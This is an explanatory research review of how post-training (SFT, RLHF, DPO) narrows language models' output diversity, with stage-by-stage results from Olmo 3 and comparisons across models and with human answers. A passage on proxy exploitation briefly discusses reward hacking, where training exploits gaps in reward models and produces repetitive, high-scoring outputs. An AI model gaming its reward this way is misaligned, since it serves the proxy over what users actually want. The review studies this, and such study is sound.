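# Is loss of output diversity a symptom of misalignment or a separate harm?

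## What does it mean for a model to lose diversity, and how has the loss been explained?

A language model loses diversity when training makes its answers more alike than they were before. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in its opening figure. Five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produce the same joke, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. The model could produce other jokes, because a single request for five jokes, each with a probability, returns different ones, including jokes about a latte in therapy and a cold brew on a gap year.

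"Narrowing" is a fall in variety that training causes. "Mode collapse" is the extreme case, where nearly all the probability sits on one output or a handful (the mode of a distribution is its most probable value). Debate about this loss of variety goes back to Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum report from a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023) reported that 25 jokes made up about 90% of its sample from ChatGPT, and that the top four made up more than half.

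Someone who asks a chat model for a single coffee joke gets a decent pun, so it isn't obvious what has gone wrong, or whether anything has. Researchers disagree about this, and their disagreement centers on how a chat model is made.

### From base model to assistant

Developers start with a base model, which only predicts how a text continues. They train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, to assign a probability to every possible next word. Randomly sampling words from those probabilities produces a continuation, and sampling again produces a different one. Given the start of a page of coffee jokes, a base model can continue in about as many ways as such pages do. It can also continue with an advertisement, which makes it a poor assistant.

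Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect requests and good answers to them, then train the model to imitate the answers, which need not come from people. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies Olmo 3, a family of open models. At this stage, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by two other language models.

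Recognizing a good answer is often easier than writing one, so the later stages of training rely on comparisons. A rater sees one request with two answers and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these marks to train a reward model, a second network that scores a single answer to a request and gives higher scores to the kind of answer raters chose. The assistant then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.

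If pushed hard enough, this process produces text that scores well for bad reasons. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward more as the assistant's probabilities move further from those of a reference model. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used the SFT model as the reference. In principle, a penalty with a high strength, β, keeps the assistant close to the reference and preserves some of its variety, while a weak penalty lets the reward dominate. Some recent training omits the penalty, including the last stage for Olmo's reasoning version, which took its reward from answers that a program could check.

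Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The preferences often come from another language model. For example, GPT models supplied some of the preferences for the non-reasoning version of Olmo.

A rater who finds two jokes equally funny generally has to pick one. Standard DPO then trains the model to favor that joke over the other, even if the rater chose at random. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes some newer variants of DPO that record a tie instead.

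The more consequential limit is that each score applies to a single answer. No rater sees the mugging joke for the fifth time, so nothing in the data marks the fifth telling as worse than the first. Wanting ten different jokes is a distributional preference, a preference about a set of outputs taken together, and no score on one joke can express it. One workaround is to put the whole set into one output. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) applied DPO to a kind of pair that ordinary preference data doesn't contain, in which the preferred text was a string of varied answers and the rejected text was a string of repetitive ones.

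Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the approach to revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that people's choices show what they want. Much of the dispute about diversity is over how much choices between two isolated answers can reveal about what people want.

### Four places where variety can fall

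The coffee case concerns how much a model's answers to a single prompt vary. Kirk and colleagues measured this by drawing 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, measuring the variety within each set, and averaging the results across prompts.

They also took one answer to each of the 500 prompts and measured the variety of that pool. This can detect a different loss, because a model might answer the same prompt differently each time and still write everything in a similar style. The web essay *Generative AI mode collapse* mentions models that refuse to write poetry without rhyme. Such a model could write distinct poems on many subjects, but a reader would soon recognize their shared style.

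Variety can also fall across models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models and found that most compared time to a river, while a smaller group compared it to weaving. Homogenization is growing similarity between different models, and it is distinct from narrowing within each one. If one model always wrote about rivers and another always wrote about weavers, each would have collapsed, but a user could still get a different metaphor by switching models. Switching wouldn't help if both always wrote about rivers.

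It is harder to say how much similarity is too much than the metaphor example suggests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 recent models from three companies. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, so the concentration is real, but the rest formed a long tail of less common comparisons (a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier) rather than a second cluster. Their larger objection is to the baseline used by Jiang and colleagues, who score similarity on a scale where 1 means identical and compare against answers to unrelated prompts, which score close to zero. Two answers to the *same* prompt share a topic and a format whatever ideas they contain. Among same-prompt pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still passed the 0.8 mark that the earlier work had treated as a sign of convergence.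 The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains after the correction. We don't know how much of it a group of human writers would show, because nobody in this exchange collected matching human answers.

Finally, what people write with a model's help can become less varied. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a review of research on output variation, cites two experiments that found this. In one, by Anderson and colleagues, different users of a language model came up with more similar ideas. In the other, by Padmakumar and He, essays written with a preference-tuned model were more alike than essays written with a base model. Measurements on the model alone would miss this loss of variety.

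### Wording, meaning and viewpoint

"Variety" can also refer to differences in wording, in content, or in the position an answer takes, and researchers usually measure these separately. They measure variety in wording by counting distinct word sequences. For content, they convert each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure the distance between the lists. For position, they run a classifier over pairs of answers to detect whether one contradicts or implies the other.

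Diversity of wording and diversity of meaning can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues found that on a story-writing task, Olmo's base model scored 0.23 for wording and 0.54 for meaning, while the trained reasoning version scored 0.80 and 0.20. A reader who checked only for repeated phrases would conclude that training had made the stories more varied.

Viewpoint is the hardest of the three to measure. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, who call the narrowing of outputs relative to training data "generative monoculture", give the example of a model that writes only positive reviews of books with a mixed reception. The reviews might praise different chapters in different words but still express the same opinion. The contradiction test only partly solves this problem. On prompts about contested topics, the trained Olmo reasoning model's answers had become much closer in meaning but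 still contradicted one another more than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the contradictions reflect a real range of positions or incoherence.

### Three readings of the loss

Researchers have proposed many causes. Zhang and colleagues list reward models that cannot represent varied tastes, optimization that favours the majority, overfitting during supervised fine-tuning, and rigid chat formats, and they add bias in the raters. Karouzos and colleagues put more weight on the composition of the training data. Identifying a cause doesn't settle what kind of problem the loss is, however. There are three main interpretations, and each implies a falsifiable prediction.

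**Proxy exploitation.** On this reading, narrowing is a familiar kind of training failure, in which training raises the reward without better serving what people want. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that a reward model learns what people approve of, and that training can exploit any gap between that and what is good. *Verbalized Sampling* argues that one such gap comes from raters' typicality bias, a tendency to favour familiar text when two answers are otherwise equally good. This slight preference produces a consistent difference in reward, which training amplifies until the model, asked for a joke, keeps telling the same one. Some practitioners already take this explanation for granted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, describes outputs with too little diversity as "repetitive, reward-hacked responses".

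If this is right, conventional answers should receive higher rewards than others that careful judges rate as equal, and further training should raise the score without producing answers that people like more. Jiang and colleagues report something close to this. They collected 25 independent human ratings per item and found that reward models matched those ratings less well on answers the raters disagreed about, even when overall quality was comparable. This is a shortcoming in the reward models, but it isn't decisive evidence of exploitation, because no single score can match 25 raters who disagree with each other.

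One explanation is **faithful reflection**: training may have delivered what people asked for. Most people ask a question once and read one answer, and they want the best answer available rather than a random draw from everything somebody might have written. A base model's variety includes errors, digressions and bad jokes. On this view, a model that returns its best coffee joke every time is doing its job, and the complaint comes from researchers who sample it fifty times, though hardly any customers do this.

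The claim is stronger than it may look, because it predicts that people who see the whole range of outputs will still choose the narrow set. If training faithfully reflected someone's preferences, that person should choose fifty river metaphors over fifty assorted ones, or at least not mind getting the river metaphors. If people reliably prefer the assorted set, then the pairwise judgements captured a real preference about single answers but not the preference about sets.

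The third possibility is **pluralism failure**, in which each answer is fine on its own but the harm lies in the lack of variety across answers. If a million people ask for a story and all get the same one, and all like it, none of them has grounds to complain about their own copy. People with minority tastes or views lose the most, since their preferred answer may never appear. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* goes further, arguing that the loss "impoverishes everyone" and ought to be a central concern of AI safety. A separate question is how a model should respond to a public with divided views. It might put all reasonable views in one answer, offer any view on request, or match the proportions in the population.

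This reading predicts a loss of diversity even when each individual answer is preferred. The Olmo stories seem to fit this prediction. The fully trained models won more than 97% of comparisons against the base model, and the stories lost 63% of their variety in meaning. But the judge was a language model that compared stories individually, so the result doesn't show which collection of stories human readers would have preferred as a whole.

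These readings are partly compatible. In the coffee case, raters may have favored the familiar pun for no good reason, a user who asks once may be content with it, and the range of jokes in circulation may still shrink. The main conflict is between proxy exploitation and faithful reflection, which differ on whether a preference for the familiar is an error. The psychology that Zhang and colleagues cite gives some support to each. People tend to judge easily read text as more truthful, which is a mistake when the text is false. They also come to like things through repeated exposure, which is much less clearly a mistake.

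How to interpret a loss of diversity can also depend on the task. Wu and colleagues found that narrowing made models more likely to write efficient code, and few people would want the lost variety back there, but they treat the loss of diverse opinions as a danger. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Output Homogenization is Task Dependent*, sort requests into eight types by the differences a user would care about. A request for the largest Spanish-speaking country has one right answer, while a request to name any Spanish-speaking country has many. When asked to roll an imaginary die, a model should give each of the six numbers equally often. A maths problem should always get the same answer, though the method may vary, while riddles should differ in substance and not just in vocabulary.

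A single request can require both consistency and variety. Dhingra gives the example of a person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The answer should never vary on which doses are dangerous, but it should present a wide range of treatments.

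## How much diversity is lost, and at which stage of training?

The studies below measure output diversity in different ways, and this accounts for some of their disagreement about which stage of training causes the loss.

### Four ways to count

The most common measure represents the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers, called a sentence embedding, and averages the distance between every pair. Identical answers score 0, and answers with nothing in common score about 1. Suppose a model tells the coffee-mugging joke, rewords it, and then tells one about a latte in therapy. The two mugging jokes might be 0.1 apart and each 0.6 from the therapy joke, which gives an average of about 0.43.

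An average distance is hard to interpret, so researchers often also report the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct answers a set contains. Four copies of one joke score 1, four unrelated jokes score 4, and three copies plus one unrelated joke score about 1.75. To calculate the score, researchers put the similarity of every pair into a square table, divide by the number of answers, and find the table's eigenvalues λ. For the three copies plus one unrelated joke, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, the shares of the two distinct jokes. The score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ), which is highest when the shares are equal.

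N-gram variety measures only wording. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" together contain six two-word sequences, four of them distinct. Long texts repeat sequences more than short ones, so Karouzos and colleagues divide the number of distinct sequences by the number expected from random draws, then average the results for sequences of one to five words.

The contradiction test detects differences of position that the other measures can miss. "The tax is fair" and "the tax is unfair" have almost the same words and lie close together in many embeddings, but this test distinguishes them. On Karouzos and colleagues' scale, a score above 1 means that contradictions outnumber implications.

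### The first suspect was RLHF

In a 2022 Conjecture post on mode collapse, the pseudonymous researcher janus compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 replied nearly every time that there was no one answer, and many words in the reply had a probability above 99%. Asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean toward 42, while text-davinci-002 leaned heavily toward 97. In one test, janus rewrote the second sentence of the reply about bugs and let text-davinci-002 continue, and it still finished with the original closing sentence, word for word.

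In the post's original title, janus blamed RLHF, but later learned that OpenAI hadn't used it on text-davinci-002 and added a correction at the top. OpenAI had instead trained the model, without a reward model, to imitate human-written answers and model outputs that human raters had scored seven out of seven.

A later post from the same company, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model didn't settle on 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's probabilities were not consistently more spread out than those of the tuned models. One reason to expect this, according to the post, is that RLHF usually includes a KL penalty and ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't. The test was small, and the post also cited a counterexample from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, in which RLHF made the model's probabilities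 more concentrated.

One commenter thought the post was wrong to measure entropy, which describes how evenly a model spreads its probability over the next word. A model can have many plausible options at every word and still end every story with a wedding. After spending hours on poetry with both models, the commenter found text-davinci-003 much harder to steer away from greeting-card verse. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, from 2024, treated the variety of next-word predictions and the variety of finished outputs as separate quantities, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected them differently in a controlled setup.

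Kirk and colleagues gave the firmest early evidence that RLHF reduces output diversity. On summarization, RLHF reduced diversity in both wording and meaning, among answers to the same prompt and across prompts. On general instruction following, they found no meaningful difference. However, they compared RLHF with SFT, so their results don't measure any diversity that SFT had already removed.

Raising the temperature, a sampling setting that gives unlikely words a better chance, did not solve the problem, although some people had told janus that temperature was the only cause. At 1.4 the bug reply barely changed, and at 1.9 it became incoherent before any new idea appeared. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why, based on tests of 14 models. The probabilities for the next word typically have a sharp peak over a few good options, followed by a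 long tail that mixes good and bad ones. A higher temperature moves probability into the whole tail, including the bad options. Cutting off the tail removes good options too, and the losses multiply. A rule that discards a fifth of the good continuations at each of ten steps leaves only about a tenth of the good outputs possible. Recent models still have this problem. When asked for a random city anywhere in the world, GPT-5.5 repeatedly gives Valparaíso in Chile.

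So the loss is in the probabilities that training produces, and the user can't undo it with a sampling setting. To find out which stage of training causes the loss, researchers need copies of the same model from before and after each stage.

### Thirteen versions of one model

Olmo 3 comes with such copies, along with its training data. Karouzos and colleagues gave 13 of them, all with 7 billion parameters, the same 15 tasks: summaries, code, mathematics and other reasoning, following instructions, stories, and questions about values. They sampled 16 answers to every prompt with the same settings. For the models that reason at length before answering, they deleted the reasoning and compared only the final answers.

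The 13 models form three lineages from one base model. Think is the reasoning version, and its SFT examples came from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct answers directly, and its 2.2 million SFT examples came from a wider mix that includes several GPT models. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. The table gives each stage's effect on average embedding distance, in percentage points of the base model's value.

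| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct lose diversity in different ways during training but end up with nearly the same amount. By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model contained about 3.4 distinct ones, and 16 from either finished model contained about 1.8. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the figure fell to 1.3. Part of that drop comes from wrong answers disappearing, but diversity also fell for stories and for questions about values, where Think lost the most.

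The 38% for Instruct needs qualifying because Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model, which had already been through SFT, rather than from the base model. This second round of SFT restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. Both rounds trained the model to imitate example answers, but variety fell when the examples came from two sources and rose when the sources were more mixed.

DPO's effect also depended on the training before it. Think had little variety left by then, so its chosen and rejected answers tended to resemble each other, which gave DPO less contrast to learn from. DPO even raised Think's variety slightly on three math and code tasks. Instruct still had some variety, and DPO removed a large part of it. The effect of the final reinforcement learning stage was just as uneven. It was small on average for Instruct, but variety fell by 37 points on GSM8K, where a program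 rewarded the right answer.

The last row of the table is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because the RL-Zero models had hardly improved on the base model at some of these tasks, and a model that has changed little will keep its variety. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first try, against 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The rewards also came mostly from automatic checks rather than preferences, and the type of check mattered. Variants trained to follow formatting instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while variants trained on pass-or-fail code tests kept 88%.

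As in the stories described earlier, answers to the open-ended tasks became more similar in meaning, while the variety of their wording, measured by n-grams, often rose and otherwise held steady.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models' answers were less diverse because the models reason before answering. When they made the models skip the reasoning, accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on geometry problems, but diversity did not recover.

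These results come from one model family at one size, with one training run per lineage. Nobody kept the Think recipe and changed only the data. The two lineages differ in their sources, formats and starting points, so although the results fit the data explanation well, they don't prove it.

### The case against DPO

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, concludes instead that SFT preserves diversity and DPO destroys it. Liu sampled ten answers to each question from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and automatically grouped answers that shared enough letter pairs. A question counted as collapsed if all ten answers fell into one group. For Zephyr, a chat model built from Mistral-7B, the share of collapsed questions rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO.

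Those percentages cover 200 questions, so the argument rests on three collapsed questions after SFT and eight after DPO. The measure also counts only complete collapse. A model that went from ten distinct answers to two would still score zero, so SFT could narrow the answers a lot without affecting the score. Liu also reports the entropy of next-word predictions, which reflects partial narrowing too. It fell from 1.175 to 1.055 after SFT and then to 0.776 after DPO, so DPO does seem to have reduced diversity more in this training chain.

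Liu's own replications show that this doesn't generalize. In Tülu 3, another open model with published stages, only one question in 200 had collapsed by the end of training. In Qwen3-14B, the rate rose from 1% in the base model to 28.5% in the finished one, but there were no intermediate versions to test. The rate also depends heavily on the method of grouping. Of all 790 questions, 40% collapsed when Liu grouped by letter pairs and 79% when grouped by embeddings.

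I don't think these results conflict with the Olmo results as much as the headlines suggest.

The Instruct lineage also lost much of its variety at DPO, after keeping some through SFT. Zephyr seems to show the same pattern more strongly.

### Models that vary too much

All of these studies compare a tuned model with its base model. That comparison shows what training removed, but not whether the tuned model's answers are too narrow, because a base model isn't a standard for how varied answers ought to be. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with people instead.

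Skobelev and colleagues measure the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. If people split evenly between yes and no, two of them agree half the time. If a model says yes 90% of the time, two of its answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The collision ratio is the model's probability divided by the human one, here 0.82 / 0.5 = 1.64. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's, and a ratio below 1 means they vary more, which the researchers call over-dispersion.

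They tested four small instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, on questions from three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for that group's answer. Three of the models were too narrow on every survey, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the smaller Qwen model started close to 1. On programming problems, the Gemma models wrote programs that were too alike, while both Qwen models wrote programs more varied in structure than the solutions people had submitted. Some of that extra variety may be worthless, since the human programs had all passed their tests and the models' programs only had to have valid Python syntax.

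Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on human answers. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model came within 10% of the human level on every survey. On code, the medians moved toward 1 from both above and below. But small amounts of data could move a model further from the human level. Early in fine-tuning, the Qwen model that had started near the human level on the surveys rose to a ratio of 2.22 on one of them before it recovered.

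The mathematics explains why imitation has no fixed direction. Write p for the human probabilities, C(p) for the chance that two human answers match, and b for the model's average error, answer by answer, over many training runs. The expected ratio is then

1 + (variance + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b) / C(p).

The variance is how much the model's probabilities change from one training run to the next. Neither the variance nor the squared error can be negative, so both can only make the output less varied. Probabilities estimated from few examples are uneven, which makes matching answers more likely. The last term can be positive or negative. It is negative when the model gives too little probability to people's most common answers, and if it is large enough, the model ends up too varied. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two matching probabilities is never larger than the square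 root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A divergence of 0.01, for example, limits the gap to 0.1, so a model that imitates its examples well enough must also copy their variety.

If Olmo imitates its sources well, its output will be as varied as theirs, whether those sources are many people or two chat models.

### Likeness between models

If narrowing came only from the accidents of each training run, different models should narrow to different answers. Mostly they don't.

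Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They tested more than 70 models and report 25 in detail. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

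The similarity scores are hard to interpret because, as Schaeffer and colleagues noted, answers to the same request look alike on this scale even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the metaphor test on 12 topics and found that time, the original example, was among the least varied. In an October 2026 revision, Jiang and colleagues describe their comparison with unrelated answers as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

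Asking for very short answers avoids this problem, because they can be compared without embeddings. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only," and ran each prompt eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees, hammer 95% of the tools, and rose 92% of the flowers. The top answer made up at least 80% of replies in 28 of the 96 categories, and 58% in the median category. When Parikh asked for any word, 46% of the replies were "serendipity". The one-word limit doesn't seem to be responsible, since oak led just as often when models could reply at any length.

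Models that avoid the most common answer tend to agree on the second most common. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of their answers were mustard. Asking for something unusual helped less than one might hope. In an earlier round with 44 models, 44% of answers to a request for an unusual fruit were durian.

Parikh compared the models with a record of what American students named first in 20 of the same categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. On average, the top answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of the students named oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of the students but came up 3 times in 828 model answers. One of the two exceptions was countries, because two thirds of the students named their own, while the models' answers were spread over Japan, France and Canada.

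The comparison is imperfect because the students listed as many examples as they could, while the models gave one. Each model was run eight times, so counting it as a single voter removes another possible distortion. On the 14 categories with full human data, the models then had the equivalent of 2.2 equally common answers, and the students had 8.9. This is the clearest evidence so far that models are more alike than people, at least for one-word answers, and it provides the human baseline that the work on metaphors lacked.

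Longer texts look less uniform. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open models write 1.13 million poems, covering 15 forms and 248 topics. They also had language models write the 70,680 prompts, so that the results would not depend on one phrasing. Each model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, but other wording differed by model family. Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, and no other model used it in more than 2%. Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

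The poems also show that a model's output can be narrower than its ability. Even the model with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words, but it seldom used most of them. Across the models, the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 published human poems. The true gap is probably smaller, because a corpus of a million poems contains many rare rhymes, which lengthen the list of pairs, so 1% of that list includes more pairs. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that models share a tendency to collapse, but not always to the same outputs. Someone who wants a different poem can still get one by switching models, though the new poem may well mention light too.

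### What the stages imply about preferences

Parikh also ran the census on three open models with published training stages, which shows where in training their answers became more like those of other models. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, the share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after SFT. It was 58% after DPO and 57% after reinforcement learning. The share also rose most at SFT in the smaller Olmo and Tülu 3, and in Tülu it fell slightly in the later stages. Use of the word "serendipity" also rose at SFT. The large Olmo's base model never produced it in 199 tries, the SFT model produced it 14% of the time, and the share fell to 2% after DPO and reinforcement learning.

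Part of the jump at SFT comes from the model learning to answer questions, since a base model may continue "Name a tree" with another instruction. Parikh therefore looked at the probabilities of the likely answers. Each base model already ranked the common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, where chance would give 17%. In the large Olmo, SFT didn't raise that share, but it put more probability on the top-ranked answer. On this evidence, part of the likeness between models comes from the text they all learned from, and SFT sharpens it. Word frequency doesn't fully explain the likeness, because drawing answers in proportion to how common the words are would give the top answer 12% on average, and the observed figure is 63%.

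Later training also makes a difference. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 share the same base model, but one is among the more conventional models in the census and the other is the third most unusual, so the difference between them arose after the base model was finished.

Preference judgments can't be the whole cause of narrowing. The Think lineage lost 62% of its variety before any training on preference pairs, and DPO removed another 4 points. Text-davinci-002, the model that started the discussion, was trained without a reward model. Explanations based on how raters choose between two answers can apply to the 23 points that Instruct lost at DPO and to the loss in Zephyr, but they don't directly explain the larger losses at SFT.

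Raters' preferences might explain some of those losses indirectly. Raters picked many of the examples that text-davinci-002 imitated. The models that wrote Olmo's SFT examples had themselves been post-trained, which could have given them a preference for familiar answers that Olmo then picked up through imitation. The stage-by-stage numbers can't rule this out, because they show when a model lost variety, not where the narrow examples came from. Karouzos and colleagues leave direct tests of the training data to future work. A useful test would fine-tune the same base model twice on the same questions, once with answers from two chat models and once with answers from several thousand people.

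## How much of the loss is only the removal of bad answers?

A base model that answers a math problem 16 times may get half of the answers wrong. If training removes the wrong ones, every common measure of diversity falls, but nobody loses anything they wanted. Some of the narrowing in tuned models must come from removing bad answers. If nearly all of it does, there is little left to explain by the competing accounts of proxy exploitation, faithful reflection and pluralism failure.

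### The case that little of value disappears

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that diversity appears to fall mostly because tuned models improve on base models in two ways. They leave out unhelpful text, and they combine in one long answer information that a base model spreads over many short ones. (Overton pluralism means presenting the range of reasonable views in a single answer.) The paper's opening example compares five base-model answers with one chat-model answer. One of the five is a useless block of computer-readable data, and the chat-model answer covers useful points from the other four.

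They tested the claim on the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They used 434 short questions on disputed topics, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and 50 open-ended questions, including requests for advice on managing time. On the disputed questions, the chat model showed the usual loss of diversity. The overlap in vocabulary between two answers to the same question rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model. But the average answer also grew from 37 words to 412. Five base answers total about 185 words, so one chat answer is long enough to contain all five.

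Lake and colleagues then looked for useful content that the chat model had dropped. For each chat answer to the open-ended questions, they drew five base answers and had GPT-4 rate how helpful each one was and how fully the chat answer covered it. The base answers with the most content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful. If training had suppressed useful content, many base answers should have been helpful but not covered.

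They also had GPT-4 sort the answers to the disputed questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly picked a side. The chat model gave both sides much more often, and its stance changed less when it was asked again. Compared with the base model, a reader therefore sees more disagreement within a single answer but less across repeated answers.

A last experiment tested whether chat answers contain anything the base model couldn't write. The researchers showed the base model some sample questions with chat answers, plus a summary of the chat answer to the question it had to answer. On the open-ended set, the closest of its five attempts shared about as much vocabulary with the chat answer as two chat answers share with each other (0.33 against 0.34). Because the summary contains much of the answer's content, this shows that the base model can produce such an answer, but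 not that it often would.

I find this fairly convincing for questions that ask for information, but I have one reservation about the helpfulness ratings. A base answer that argues one side in 37 words may score badly because it is short or one-sided. If so, the test could not detect the loss of good one-sided answers, because it would already have counted them as unhelpful.

The study also left out coding, rewriting, summarization and creative writing. That matters because gathering answers into one reply only works when they can be combined. One reply can include several views about Noah's Ark, but a reader who wants a bedtime story can't use five merged plots.

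### Separating errors from real narrowing

When a program can check answers, researchers can measure how much of the lost diversity comes from removing wrong ones. Karouzos and colleagues did this for six of the tasks they gave to Olmo 3. They measured the average embedding distance among all 16 answers to a prompt, then among only the correct ones. If training merely removed errors, the distance among correct answers should stay the same. If that distance also falls, the model has narrowed the range of its good answers too.

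On HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions, the average distance between all answers fell by 0.318, from 0.411 for the base model to 0.093 for the finished Instruct model. Between correct answers, it fell by 0.032, from 0.123 to 0.091. The second drop is about 10% of the first, so roughly nine tenths of the lost variety came from programs that didn't work.

The table repeats this calculation for five of the other tasks and lists the results beside the shares that Karouzos and colleagues give in their text.

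| Task | All answers, base to Instruct | Correct answers, base to Instruct | Real narrowing, calculated as above | Real narrowing, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |
| MBPP (code) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| Algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
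| Geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% | 83% |

Karouzos and colleagues don't explain why their shares differ from this simple calculation. Most of the gaps are small and could come from averaging differently. The gap is larger for MBPP, a second Python test. The two figures there, 38% and 62%, add up to 100%, so the 38% in the text may be the share due to errors, given by mistake. A separate measure also supports the 62% figure. The average structural distance between correct MBPP programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval, the same measure didn't change for Instruct.

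The HumanEval figure probably understates the narrowing. Measuring the distance between correct answers to a problem requires at least two of them, and by one of the published counts the base model solved only 14% of the problems at least once in 16 tries, compared with 98% for Instruct. The base model's figure therefore comes from a few problems, presumably easy ones with fewer ways to solve them.

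The IFEval figure may be too high. IFEval counts an answer as correct if it follows checkable instructions about format, such as a word limit. A muddled answer of the right length passes, so some of the narrowing counted as real could still be the removal of bad answers that passed the check.

Variety among correct answers to a math problem can be useful. Many systems sample a model repeatedly and take the most common answer, which works only if the samples differ. Karouzos and colleagues compared two Olmo models that both solved about 49% of the algebra problems on the first try. Voting over 16 answers added 15 points for the RL-Zero model trained on math and 7 points for the Think model with its reasoning switched off, whose correct answers were about half as varied. Variety among the wrong answers, which the calculation counts as error, presumably helped too, because wrong answers that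 differ from each other are less likely to outvote the correct one.

### More good answers, or more different ones?

A tuned model can repeat itself more than its base model and still give more distinct good answers, because more of its answers are good. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures this as effective semantic diversity, the number of valid outputs that differ in meaning divided by the number sampled. Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which eight run, and all eight do different things. It scores 8/32, or 25%. If 24 of a tuned model's 32 programs run but do only 12 different things, it scores 12/32, or 38%, even though half of its working programs are duplicates.

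Shypula and colleagues avoided relying on a judge by using 108 programming prompts that describe an input, such as a list of numbers, without saying what the program should do with it. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. They counted two programs as the same if they returned identical results on every input.

The results resembled the invented example. Every kind of tuning raised effective diversity above the base model's, and models trained with reinforcement learning scored well above those trained only with SFT. DPO's advantage over SFT was too small to distinguish from chance. Among the valid programs, the preference-tuned models generally produced more duplicates than the SFT models. So preference tuning made valid programs less varied, but it increased their number by more than enough to compensate.

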